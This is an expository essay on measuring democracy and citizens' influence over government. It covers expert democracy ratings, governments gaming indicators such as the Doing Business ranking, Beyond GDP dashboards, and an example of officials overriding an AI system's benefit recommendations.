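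The size of the decline depends heavily on how countries are weighted. The average level of democracy across countries has fallen by 10% since its peak in 2012 and is back at its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the average has fallen by 30% since 2003 and is back at its 1978 level. Nord and colleagues emphasise the second figure because democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people have it. This is a fair argument, but weighting by population makes the result depend on a few very large countries. In their report, 74% of people live in autocracies, and India alone accounts for about 18 percentage points of that.

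The United States also had a large effect in 2025, when it lost its status as a liberal democracy. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026) puts V-Dem's score for the country beside those of Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company:

| Rating of the United States | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | Fall in 2025, as a share of the scale |
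|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 90 | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| EIU Democracy Index (0 to 10) | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |

All three organisations recorded a fall, but V-Dem's is six times as large as Freedom House's. This may be partly because V-Dem gives a lot of weight to checks on the executive. Its score for the legislature's power to restrain the president fell by a third in one year, while its scores for elections hardly changed. All three organisations rely on experts who follow much the same news, so their errors are probably correlated, and their agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would be.

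### Whether the experts have become gloomier

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, a 2024 paper by the American political scientists Little and Meng, questioned whether the worldwide decline in democracy was real. They looked for indicators that need little judgement, such as whether the ruling party lost an election. Ruling parties had lost at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. An index of whether voters had several parties to choose from rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s and then held steady. Leaders reached a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They seriously tried to evade it in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. Governments jailed more journalists than before, but murders of journalists had fallen since about 2008.

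Little and Meng suspected that the experts had become stricter. In their account,

change in average score = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

V-Dem's model can correct for an expert who is stricter than the others. But if all the experts grow stricter at once, perhaps because they read more about threats to democracy, the result looks like a real decline. Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, concede that the model would probably fail to detect this.

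Rulers may instead have switched to subtler methods, which experts notice but which don't show up in simple counts. Little and Meng reply that if these methods worked, rulers should be winning more elections, and they aren't. However, unpopular rulers might cheat just enough to keep winning as often as before. Little and Meng acknowledge this possibility but know of no evidence for it.

Knutsen and colleagues answered with several tests. If experts had become gloomier in general, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere, but from 2012 to 2022 V-Dem's electoral index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. The experts can also revise their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4% had done so since 2019, and they didn't tend to make them harsher. The uneven pattern is decent evidence against a bias that affects all countries equally, but it doesn't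 rule out one that mainly affects countries in the news. The small number of revisions is weaker evidence, since an expert who has become stricter may never go back to a rating from 2011.

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested the suspicion more directly with an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. About half answered a question about the world before assessing the trend in their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), those who answered about the world first rated their own country's trend 0.31 on average, and the others rated it 0.35. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.02).

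The researchers also asked about the quality of local restaurants, and experts who had thought about world democracy first were clearly gloomier, by 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep general gloom out of their own subject. This is too generous to the experts, because the confidence interval for the democracy question also includes an effect of 0.08. Answering one survey question is also a poor proxy for reading ten years of headlines. The study's better evidence is that experts' actual V-Dem ratings followed their views of their own country more closely than their views of the world.

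In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used easily observable features of a country to predict the scores that existing indices would give it. The predicted scores also decline, but later and more mildly than the scores in some of the original indices, and the average level of democracy has fallen modestly at most. Two of the four researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also signed V-Dem's reply to Little and Meng, so they had no obvious reason to play down the decline.

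In a closing response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng say there is considerable agreement about the facts to be explained, and that both explanations may be partly true. The case for a real decline is strongest for freedom of expression, where V-Dem finds the most damage. The rising number of jailed journalists also supports it. Gorokhovskaia's reply for Freedom House, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), likewise attributes most of the decline the organization recorded to civil liberties, which election results barely reflect. The case for a collapse in election quality worldwide is much weaker.

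### Why countable facts are easier to satisfy on paper

A democracy index that drops the experts and uses only facts that anyone can check can still mislead. A government can change many of these facts without giving citizens any more influence, much as some governments changed their rules to climb a World Bank ranking for business. Under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, for example, Turkey adopted term limits while centralising power, and an index that gives a point for term limits would have raised its score.

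Countable indicators can also set a very low bar. One of those used by Little and Meng rates the competitiveness of legislatures in seven steps, and the bottom five are all for countries where the opposition has no seats. A country can therefore reach the sixth step if its ruler lets a token opposition party win a few seats. Knutsen and colleagues give an extreme example, a mock indicator that counts a country as democratic if its name includes the word "democratic". Everyone would code it the same way, but it would count North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, as democratic.

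Experts can take such tricks into account because they can ask what a rule does in practice. But outsiders can't check expert judgement by repeating a count, and a government that dislikes its score can blame the raters. In a 2022 working paper, Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora of the Indian prime minister's Economic Advisory Council complained that V-Dem and similar projects relied on a few unknown experts, and they encouraged Indian think tanks to produce their own indices. The complaint has some merit, even though it came from a government with an obvious interest in a better score. V-Dem publishes its experts' individual ratings, but not their names.

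Recording countable facts also takes judgement. For instance, when the ruling party has split, someone has to decide who counts as its candidate. For a sample of cases in a widely used database of elections, two coders agreed 83% of the time on average, and 58% of the time on the indicator they agreed on least.

### Whether policy follows public opinion

Another approach is to measure whether citizens' wishes change what the government does, rather than rate its institutions. This would be particularly useful if AI came to draft most laws. Democracy ratings might hardly change, because elections could stay clean and parliament could keep its formal powers, but a measure of whether policy follows opinion could still fall.

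The best-known example is Gilens and Page's study, which found little sign that average citizens influence American policy. They counted a proposal as adopted if the change happened within four years. "Average" meant people at the middle of the income distribution, and "affluent" meant those richer than 90% of the population. The table shows their estimates for each group, with the wishes of the others held constant:

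| Support for a proposal | Chance of adoption if one in five are in favour | Chance of adoption if four in five are in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Among affluent citizens | about 18% | about 45% |
| Among average citizens | about 30% | about 30% |

In Dahl's terms, *M* would be about 0.27 for affluent citizens and about zero for average ones. But this is only an analogy, because Gilens and Page observed which proposals passed and could not change anyone's wishes to see whether the outcome changed.

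Among the study's critics, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the 185 of its 1,779 proposals on which majorities of rich and middle-income Americans disagreed (*When Do the Rich Win?*, 2017). The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%. If coin tosses had decided all 185, the rich would have done at least this well about 23% of the time, so the split does not prove oligarchy. Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) finds that Gilens and Page's model tends to greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens.

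The critics' count also has problems. It treats a proposal as agreed if 85% of the rich and 55% of the middle support it, although support is much higher among the rich. And agreement doesn't give average citizens influence. If they get what they want only because richer people want it too, they will stop getting it when richer people change their minds. The evidence is consistent with the middle class having a fair amount of influence, but also with it getting what it wants because richer people happen to agree. Researchers could better distinguish the two with a larger sample of real disagreements, but they can't create more of them.

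The method also requires honest polls and a public record of government decisions. In a dictatorship, people may be afraid to tell pollsters what they think, and the government may decide what pollsters can ask. The government can also use the media it owns to persuade people to want certain policies, and then enact them. Policy would then follow opinion very closely, and the measure would greatly overstate the public's influence.

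### Quotas and staged elections

Rulers also change the things that foreigners measure. *How Autocrats Weaponize Women's Rights* (Bjarnegård and Zetterberg, 2022) describes "autocratic genderwashing", in which an autocrat takes credit for advances in gender equality to draw attention away from rigged elections or human rights abuses. Quotas for women in parliament suit this purpose well. *Women's Political Empowerment* (Sundström, Paxton and colleagues, 2015) notes that international bodies have urged their members to fill at least 30% of elected posts with women. Women's share of seats was also an official indicator for one of the UN's Millennium Development Goals. A ruler can reach such a target by decree and choose loyal women to fill the seats.

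In Rwanda's July 2024 election, women won 51 of the 80 seats in the lower house, the highest share in the world, and President Paul Kagame officially won 99% of the vote. The count of women is accurate, but it is a mistake to infer from it that Rwandans, or even Rwandan women, have much say over the government. Foreigners do seem to make this mistake. In survey experiments in Sweden and the United States, Bush and Zetterberg (2021) found that people thought an autocracy more democratic if it had more women in parliament.

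V-Dem's own index of women's political empowerment partly has the same problem, because one of its three dimensions is women's presence in formal political positions. The other two, civil liberties and participation in civil society, are harder to change by decree. Sundström and colleagues ask, for instance, whether women can discuss politics freely and whether the courts treat them as equals. A quota adopted for cynical reasons may still do women some good, since women in parliament can press for better laws on inheritance or domestic violence.

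Staged elections are a cruder method. North Korea reported a turnout of 99.99% in 2019, in an election with one approved candidate per seat. Judged by turnout alone, it would be among the most democratic countries. But few people believe such a figure, and winning nearly all the votes also counts against a government on Little and Meng's indicators. A cautious ruler might therefore prefer to report a more believable result, such as a turnout of 68% and a narrow win.

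More plausible fraud can still leave traces. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2016) found that far more Russian polling stations reported round percentages, such as a turnout of exactly 90%, than chance would explain. People who invent numbers tend to choose round ones. But Knutsen and colleagues warn that once researchers publish such a test, officials can learn to invent less regular numbers. The test then detects less fraud even if there is just as much.

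### Checking economic growth from space

Citizens' influence has no known true value against which to check a government's claims, but satellite records of night-time light provide a rough check on claims about economic output. Cities usually get brighter as they get richer. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), by the economist Luis Martínez, compared reported GDP with night-time light for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and allowed the relationship to vary with Freedom House's rating of each country.

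Martínez compared reported GDP growth with growth in night-time light and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%. Suppose a 10% increase in light goes with 2% reported growth in democracies but 2.7% in autocracies. If growth produces the same extra light in both, the autocracies are overstating theirs by 35%. This compounds, so an economy that really grew by 3% a year but was reported to grow by 4.05% would appear to have grown by 121% after 20 years instead of 81%.

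Differences in the kind of growth are unlikely to explain this pattern. Autocracies might grow more through mines or heavy industry, which may add less light per dollar than shops and housing, but the gap remained after Martínez allowed for many such differences. It was also larger in parts of GDP that depend heavily on the government's own figures, such as investment and public spending. And it appeared where governments had a motive to overstate growth. Very poor countries can lose access to cheap World Bank loans if their reported income is too high, and Martínez found the overstatement mainly in countries that had already passed that limit.

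The method still has weaknesses. The older satellites blurred their images and could not register increases in light in city centres that were already very bright. The estimate is an average, so it doesn't prove that any particular country lies. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, for instance, used night-time light to argue in *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017) that China had grown at least as fast as it reported. Martínez also relied on Freedom House's experts to tell autocracies from democracies, though it would matter less if the experts became stricter or more lenient overall, because he compared countries with one another.

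### Who controls the data

The light readings act as an audit measure for GDP because the governments concerned neither collect them nor edit them. Few of the data that bear on human influence have this advantage:

| Data | Producer | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, labour share, employment | Its statistics office | Change the figures, the method or the staff |
| Turnout and election results | Its election authority | Invent them |
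| Quotas, term limits, lists of official AI systems | The government itself | Adopt rules it ignores, leave systems off the list |
| Opinion polls | Polling firms, universities | Ban questions, frighten people into silence |
| AI use and online content | Companies | Order or forbid publication |
| Expert ratings | V-Dem, Freedom House, the EIU | Restrict access and threaten local sources, but not edit the scores |
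| Night-time light | Foreign satellite operators | Almost nothing |

Democracies have safeguards for official statistics, but these depend partly on whoever is in power. In August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the American labour share, hours after it reported weak job growth. He said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. The bureau continued to publish, and there is no sign that its staff began to falsify data. But the next head knows that publishing an unwelcome figure can lead to dismissal.

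Human influence is also a harder case than GDP. A ruler who exaggerates economic growth would usually welcome real growth too, but one who exaggerates citizens' influence may want that influence to fall, as Douglas warned. Such a ruler would then gain when the indicator is high and actual influence is low, and so would have no reason to increase citizens' influence instead of distorting the figures.

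Satellite images don't help much with this, because they can't show whether a minister changed a bill after reading a petition. The data that governments find hardest to falsify tend to reveal little about influence, which is best measured through polls, court records and interviews. A practical compromise is to pair each official figure with one from a source the government can't edit. The labour share could be checked against a university's survey of earnings, and a government's list of its AI systems against suppliers' sales records or interviews with former officials. If a government bans the survey or threatens the officials, whoever publishes the figures should report this beside the missing value, in words if no score can express it.

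## How one set of measures changes for different audiences: the search for alternatives to GDP

Statisticians, finance ministers and voters need different things from the same figures, so anyone who measures human influence will have to present the results in more than one form. People who want to supplement GDP have faced this problem for decades. They have turned much the same material into long tables, single numbers, interactive websites and budget rules, each of which leaves out something different.

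Doubts about GDP are almost as old as the figure itself. Simon Kuznets, the economist who prepared the first official US estimates of national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from them, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026). When a logging company fells a forest, GDP includes the timber sales but does not subtract the loss of the forest. It also excludes unpaid work, such as caring for a sick parent.

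### From a French commission to the United Nations

In 2008 Nicolas Sarkozy, then president of France, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on better measures of economic and social progress. Their 2009 report recommended shifting emphasis from what an economy produces to how well people live. It covered political voice as well as health, education, work and the environment. The commission wanted figures on present well-being kept apart from figures on whether it can last, because combining them would be as useless as a car gauge that added speed to remaining fuel.

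In 2024 the UN's member states asked for "a limited number" of indicators to complement GDP. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 14 experts in May 2025, Stiglitz among them, and a year later this UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP published *Counting What Counts* (2026). It proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators:

| Component | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
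| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, satisfaction with public services |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's hourly pay compared with men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Environmental assets, trust in other people, confidence in the civil service |

In October 2025, participants at a UN event were still asking for 15 to 20 indicators (United Nations, 2026). Short lists tend to grow because people complain when a subject they care about is missing, and they complain about the longer list too. At the launch, Pakistan's delegate objected that the group measured peace only by deaths in conflict.

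### How the group chose, and what it left out

The group preferred indicators that are easy to understand, relevant to policy, based on internationally agreed methods and supported by regular data for much of the world. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which UN members adopted in 2015, so most countries can start at once. Relying on the SDGs also means that existing statistics shaped much of the list, a pattern the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry called "data inertia" in *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016). Even the established data can be sparse. Nearly 80% of countries have figures for the share of women who suffered violence from a partner in the past year, but only for 2018.

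None of the 31 indicators measures whether citizens' choices change what their government does. The closest are satisfaction with the last experience of public services and confidence in the civil service, and an efficient dictatorship could do well on both. The SDGs include a closer indicator, the share of people who believe that decision-making is inclusive and responsive, but the group did not choose it. So political voice, which the 2009 report covered separately, has no indicator in the UN's dashboard.

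There are two likely reasons. Many of the people the group consulted warned it against politically sensitive indicators. The group also decided to measure only outcomes and leave out "enablers", its term for the conditions that help a society do well. It counts inclusive governance as an enabler. Leaving out enablers is sensible when measuring well-being, but in a measure of human influence, having a say is the outcome to be measured.

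The group compares the possible effects of AI to those of the printing press, but none of its indicators currently concerns AI. It wants a standing body of experts to revise the indicators as technology changes.

The public got a much simpler version. Guterres's speech at the launch, printed as a column in a Philippine newspaper (Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard's indicators to life* (2026)), described the dashboard as four areas and named no indicators, so listeners could agree with the aim but could not check their own country against it. Under current well-being, he mentioned work, health, education, security, institutions and the environment, but not life satisfaction or loneliness.

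### How governments responded

Most governments welcomed the report at the launch on 7 May 2026, but a United Nations transcript of the meeting shows that they wanted different things from it. The Philippines, speaking for a group of middle-income countries, wanted the indicators to help decide who gets cheap loans and other support. New Zealand, also speaking for Canada and Australia, replied that this should not be their main purpose, because other indices already serve that purpose. Pakistan's delegate said that if money might depend on the indicators, governments needed to know how they would be weighed.

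Russia's delegate objected to subjective measures, arguing that they leave "broad room for interpretation" and might cost countries financing. China's delegate wanted more weight given to objective, quantifiable indicators and to data from the UN and governments. Their concern is reasonable, because people in different cultures may answer a question about life satisfaction differently even if they are equally content. But survey answers are among the few data that come from citizens themselves, and official statistics are the data governments can most easily edit. The expert group seems aware of this, since it asks universities and campaigners to produce their own analyses of subjects where governments may have conflicts of interest, such as human rights and governance.

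The British delegate concluded from the SDGs, which have more than 200 indicators, that a set of indicators has less influence on decisions when it becomes too complex or too remote from planning and budgeting. Britain tracks 59 indicators of well-being, according to the United Nations, while Mexico has matched 21 of the expert group's 31 indicators to its own data.

By September 2026 more than 160 governments, organisations and others had sent the UN their views. Some wanted the dashboard to have no headline number, some wanted a few and some wanted a single index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia, and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

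### One number for everyone, or one for each reader

A headline number requires converting unlike things to a common scale, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call *commensuration*. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998) describes how this turns differences of kind into differences of amount. For example, a teacher might mark a poem and a lab report out of 20. Her pupils can then see who did better overall, but they can't tell from the marks what was good about the poem.

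The expert group could not agree on a headline number, but it offers two illustrations. One adjusts household income per person for inequality, and a simple version would be

adjusted income = income × (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G*₀)

*G* is the country's Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. *G*₀ is a fixed reference value, such as the median across countries in a base year. Suppose *G*₀ is 0.36. A country with an income of $20,000 per person and a Gini coefficient of 0.52 gets an adjusted income of $15,000. A more equal country, with an income of $16,000 per person and a Gini coefficient of 0.28, gets $18,000 and moves ahead of the first.

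The other illustration also lowers the figure if health, the environment or another item falls short of a benchmark. The size of each reduction should reflect how much people care about that item, which has to be estimated. Researchers have estimates for the value of a longer life, but not for most of the other items.

Adding human influence to such an index would require putting a price on it, by estimating how much income people would give up for a say in government. Some people would refuse to name an amount. Espeland studied such a case in Arizona, where the federal government wanted to build a dam that would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation. The Yavapai who lived there rejected the idea that any sum of money could replace their land. Many citizens feel the same about their vote, and most countries forbid them to sell it.

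The OECD's Better Life Index, which appeared online in 2011, left this choice to its readers. It scored countries from 0 to 10 on 11 topics, such as housing, health and civic engagement, and let each visitor rate the importance of every topic from 0 to 5. A country's total was the average of its scores, weighted by those ratings. With two topics and two invented countries, it works like this:

| | Country A | Country B |
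|---|---|---|
| Income | 9 | 5 |
| Civic engagement | 3 | 8 |
| Total for a visitor who rates income 5 and civic engagement 1 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Total for a visitor who rates income 1 and civic engagement 5 | 4.0 | 7.5 |

Letting readers choose the weights is more honest than hiding the weights in an appendix, and it makes people think about what they value. But it loses the main advantage of a headline number, that everybody argues about the same one. If the total falls, a minister can say that the critics chose the wrong weights.

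Visitors also had less freedom than it seemed. In *OECD's 'Better Life Index'* (2012), Jérôme Kasparian and Antoine Rolland tried all possible weights and found that 16 countries could come first, but that only Australia, Canada and Sweden did so for a substantial share of the weights. For most pairs of countries, the same one ranked higher whatever the weights. Visitors also could not change what the OECD measured. For civic engagement this included voter turnout, which is weak evidence of influence.

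### Getting the figures into a budget

New Zealand tried to make ministers use well-being figures in spending decisions. Its Treasury published the Living Standards Framework in 2011 and added a dashboard in 2018. In May 2019, Jacinda Ardern's government presented its first "Wellbeing Budget". Its priorities included mental health and children's well-being, and agencies that wanted new money had to explain how their plans would improve people's lives. A 2020 law required each government to state its well-being objectives in the budget process and the Treasury to report on well-being at least every four years.

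A budget affects decisions more directly than any of the other formats, but it favours benefits that an agency can promise within a few years, so slow changes such as a loss of trust are easy to leave out. Agencies also have a reason to describe plans they already had in the new vocabulary. The legal duty was fairly easy to meet, since each government chose its own objectives and could list existing ones.

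Ardern's party lost the 2023 election, and the next government dropped the "Wellbeing Budget" label from its first budget in 2024. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP nevertheless cites New Zealand's well-being budgets among its evidence that such measures last once they are part of ordinary government business. The group adds that many of these schemes are recent and need support from successive governments, and New Zealand's experience supports this caveat better than the claim that they last.

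### Putting the story back

Merry studied how indicators lose their context as they pass from one group of people to another. A woman might tell an interviewer that her husband pushed her at the top of the stairs and that she has been afraid of him since. The interviewer ticks a box for "pushed". A statistics office adds up the ticks, the UN publishes a percentage for the country, and a diplomat compares it with a neighbouring country's. The diplomat sees a precise figure but doesn't know about the stairs or the fear, and the people who could explain the figure are no longer involved.

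One remedy is to publish written accounts of events alongside the scores. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, scores countries once a year and runs a monthly Democracy Tracker. According to the *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026), the organisation's analysts have written short reports on events in 173 countries since August 2022. Each report describes an event, links to the sources, lists which of 29 aspects of democracy the event affected, and rates the effect on a five-point scale from exceptionally negative to exceptionally positive.

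In December 2025, for example, Pakistan created a commission to protect religious minorities. International IDEA's tracker counts this as a significant change for freedom of religion, but International IDEA adds in the text that the law excludes the Ahmadi community, a long-persecuted group. A yearly score could not show this exclusion. The tradeoff is that the event ratings don't support comparisons between countries or over time, which International IDEA warns readers against making.

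The tracker would be poorly suited to detecting gradual disempowerment. Analysts report an event if it will very likely change one of the yearly scores, or if it is notable and very likely to have a significant effect within 12 months. If a ministry handed one more kind of decision to AI every month, each step might be too small to qualify, although the analysts do ask whether an event belongs to a longer pattern. If journalists exposed the practice three years later, the findings would go into the country's background profile, because long-standing problems don't count as new events. A yearly report on slow changes would be a useful addition.

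Another remedy is to let the people concerned choose the indicator. Katherine Trebeck, a political economist, proposed "cornerstone indicators", simple figures that depend on many other things going well. Her example is the number of girls who cycle to school, which depends on safe roads, affordable bicycles and parents who let their daughters go out alone. The design group Dark Matter Labs piloted the idea with residents of Västerås in Sweden, and one resulting indicator was the number of people who enjoy not owning a car.

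Anyone in Västerås can understand that figure and argue about it, but it is of little use to a statistician in Peru. If the figure fell, the city would still have to find out why. A cornerstone indicator for human influence might be the number of people who got an official to change a decision in the past year.

### One measure for four audiences

Suppose a benefits agency has an AI system that recommends a decision on every application for housing support, and an official makes the final decision. The agency wants to report how often officials depart from the recommendation, and why. Last year the system made 200,000 recommendations, and officials departed from 6,000 of them, or 3%, down from 4% the year before. They gave missing information as the reason in 2,400 cases, hardship in 1,500 and a misread rule in 900. In the other 1,200 they gave no reason.

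These figures have already lost some context. An official may have written that a father sleeps in his car so that his children can have the only bedroom, and the agency's database records "hardship". The agency could then write the results up for a statistics office:

> Officials departed from 3.0% of 200,000 recommendations, down from 4.0% the previous year. A departure is a final decision that differs from the recommendation in outcome, or in amount by at least $1 a week. The reason was missing information in 40% of departures, hardship in 25% and a misread rule in 15%. The other 20% had no recorded reason.

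For the legislature:

> Officials now overrule the AI in three cases out of 100, down from four. We do not know whether the AI has improved or officials have less time to check it. We ask members to fund an independent review of 500 accepted recommendations, which would help to settle this.

For the regulator:

> The northern office accepted all but 9 of its 9,000 recommendations. Its officials typically spent 11 seconds on a file, compared with four minutes nationally. None of the nine departures has a recorded reason. The case files are attached.

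And for the public:

> A computer suggests an answer to your application, and a person decides. Last year, people changed the suggested answer in 3 cases out of 100, most often because the computer did not have all the facts. If we are missing something about your situation, tell us before we decide.

| Audience | Keeps | Drops | Invites people to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics office | Definitions, totals, categories of reasons | Individual cases, what officials were able to check | Compare years and agencies |
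| Legislature | The trend and the doubt about its cause | Definitions, reasons, differences between offices | Fund a review, or set a minimum rate |
| Regulator | The unusual office and its files | The national trend | Inspect that office |
| Public | What applicants can do | The trend, most of the reasons | Send missing facts, or ask for a person to look again |

All four versions are accurate, but a reader of only one could easily misuse it. Suppose legislators find 3% worryingly low and require officials to depart from at least 5% of recommendations. The agency would then need 4,000 more departures a year, and under the statistics office's definition it could get them by changing 4,000 awards by $1 a week. The legislators wouldn't anticipate this, because their version left out the definition.

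The minimum would be a mistake even if nobody cheated, because the rate alone doesn't show whether officials are doing their job. Suppose the review samples 500 accepted recommendations and finds that officials should have overruled 20 of them, or 4%. That suggests about 7,760 mistakes among the 194,000 recommendations they accepted. If 4,500 of the 6,000 departures corrected a real mistake, officials caught about 37% of the system's mistakes. Because the sample is only 500, the true share could be from about 28% to 47%.

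If the system then made half as many mistakes, and officials caught 60% of them while making as many unnecessary departures as before, the departure rate would fall to about 2.6%. The officials would be better at correcting the AI, but the agency would be further from its 5% minimum.

The share of mistakes that officials catch is therefore a much better measure, but it requires a yearly review and a paragraph of explanation. Many legislators won't read the paragraph, and if the British delegate is right about the SDGs, a measure that only specialists can follow will have little effect on decisions. Anyone can understand the departure rate, which makes it more likely to get attention but also easier to satisfy without giving officials any real influence.

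The agency could reasonably publish the 3% for everyone, with the 37% and its range beside it. Legislators could use the 3% to decide when to ask questions, but they should not attach a penalty to it. If they want to require something, it should be the review, done by people the agency neither chooses nor pays.

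## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

Few indicators have influenced lawmaking as much as the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. The Bank, an international lender owned by its member governments, published the ranking in its annual *Doing Business* reports, which ran from 2003 to 2019. It ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized firm. Presidents and prime ministers publicly promised a better rank, and many changed laws to get one.

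### How the ranking worked

The first Doing Business report had five indicators for 133 countries. Later editions ranked 190 countries on ten topics, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. To make countries comparable, the Bank asked local lawyers, accountants and other experts about an imaginary standard firm. They were to assume that the firm followed every rule and was in the country's largest business city, or in one of the two largest if the country had more than 100 million people. For construction permits, for example, they estimated how many procedures and days and how much money it took to build a warehouse legally.

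The Bank scaled each answer from 0 for the worst value to 100 for the best, averaged the scores within each topic, averaged the ten topics with equal weights and ranked the countries by the result. In *Doing Business 2020*, India's topic scores ran from 41.2 for enforcing contracts to 89.4 for getting electricity and averaged 71.0, which put India 63rd. A country generally gained points for anything that cut a firm's time or costs. A few indicators rewarded safeguards, such as checks on the quality of buildings, but a country got no credit for protecting workers or the environment.

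A single rank was easy to report. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that online media mentioned the Doing Business ranking more often than seven rival indices combined from 2010 to 2017. Investors used the ranking as shorthand for a well-run economy, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used some Doing Business indicators to decide which countries to fund. President Vladimir Putin set a target of raising Russia from 120th to 20th by 2018. The Bank had hoped for this kind of competition, and its staff wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

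### Evidence that governments responded

Doshi and colleagues tested whether the ranking itself changed what governments did. They first looked for a break in 2006, when the Bank began to rank every country. Their data covered 134 countries and four measures of how hard it is to start a business: procedures, days, cost and the minimum capital a founder must pay in. In simplified form, their model was

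ln *y*ₜ = *a* × ln *y*ₜ₋₁ + *b* × ranked + *c* × year + other factors

*y* is one of the four measures, and "ranked" is 0 before 2006 and 1 from then on. A negative *b* means the measure fell more than its earlier trend would predict. The estimate of *b* was about −0.02 for procedures and −0.05 for cost, or 2% fewer procedures and 5% lower costs in the first year. Because each year's value also depends on the previous year's, these effects would eventually grow to about 9% and 15%. Days and minimum capital showed no clear break.

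This evidence is fairly weak. Both estimates narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The Bank also ranked all countries at once, so there was no unranked group to compare them with. Anything else that sped up reform worldwide around 2006 would therefore look like an effect of the ranking. On the other hand, the Bank had published the underlying data since 2002 and lists of the best and worst countries in 2005, so some governments had probably responded before the full ranking appeared.

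More than 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. From 2007 to 2014 these countries carried out an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They rose 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13. They gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the others, which suggests that they chose reforms that would count toward the ranking. The two groups started from similar ranks and growth rates. But a government that sets up such a committee is probably already keener on reform, and nobody had recorded when each committee was formed.

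An experiment on 150 American investment professionals gives clearer evidence of why governments cared. Everyone read the same four facts about an unnamed country: its growth, inflation, unemployment and income. One group was also told that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third was given no rank. They then rated how likely they were to recommend investing there, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those told it ranked 30th scored 1.13 points higher than those told it ranked 130th, but only 0.15 higher than those given no rank, a difference that could easily be chance. A bad rank therefore put investors off, while a good one made little difference. The experiment doesn't show that anyone invests less in practice, when they have much more information.

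### India's rise from 142nd to 63rd

Narendra Modi, who became India's prime minister in 2014, promised to bring the country into the top 50 and later into the top 30. About a month after he announced the effort, the department in charge published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly. According to the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. The bureau also published a table of ranks by topic, from which these are taken:

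| Topic | 2016 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permits | 183 | 27 |
| Resolving insolvency | 136 | 52 |
| Trading across borders | 133 | 68 |
| Getting electricity | 70 | 22 |
| Starting a business | 155 | 136 |
| Enforcing contracts | 178 | 163 |
| Overall | 130 | 63 |

The bureau's table left out India's rankings for registering property, where it was still 154th in 2020, and protecting minority investors, where it had slipped from 7th to 13th in the last year.

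India's largest gain was in construction permits, where it rose from 181st to 52nd in a single edition. The Bank collected its data only in Delhi and Mumbai, where a few percent of Indians live, so reforms in those two cities were enough to produce such a gain. For example, PHDCCI's *India jumps 14 spots in Ease of Doing Business rankings 2020* (2021), from an Indian chamber of commerce, lists one reform of building permits that applied only in Delhi, and the abolition of some company registration fees in both cities. However, the central government also pressed the rest of the country to reform, with a 98-point plan and its own ranking of the states.

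Progress was much slower where it depended on the courts. An official can shorten a form within a year, but clearing a backlog of cases takes judges, money and time. A company in the two cities still needed 1,445 days to settle a commercial dispute, almost three times the average in rich countries, according to the World Bank's *Reforms in Four Areas Including Resolving Insolvency* (2019).

Part of the rise also came from changes in how the Bank calculated its scores. In the 2018 edition India jumped 30 places, from 130th to 100th. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa recalculated this rise using a consistent method in the Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (2018). For example, when the Bank changed how it scored access to credit, India's score for the same year fell from 81.25 to 65. They multiplied all later credit scores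 by 81.25/65, or 1.25, so that the change of method would not look like a change in India. After they adjusted for every such change in method, India rose only five places.

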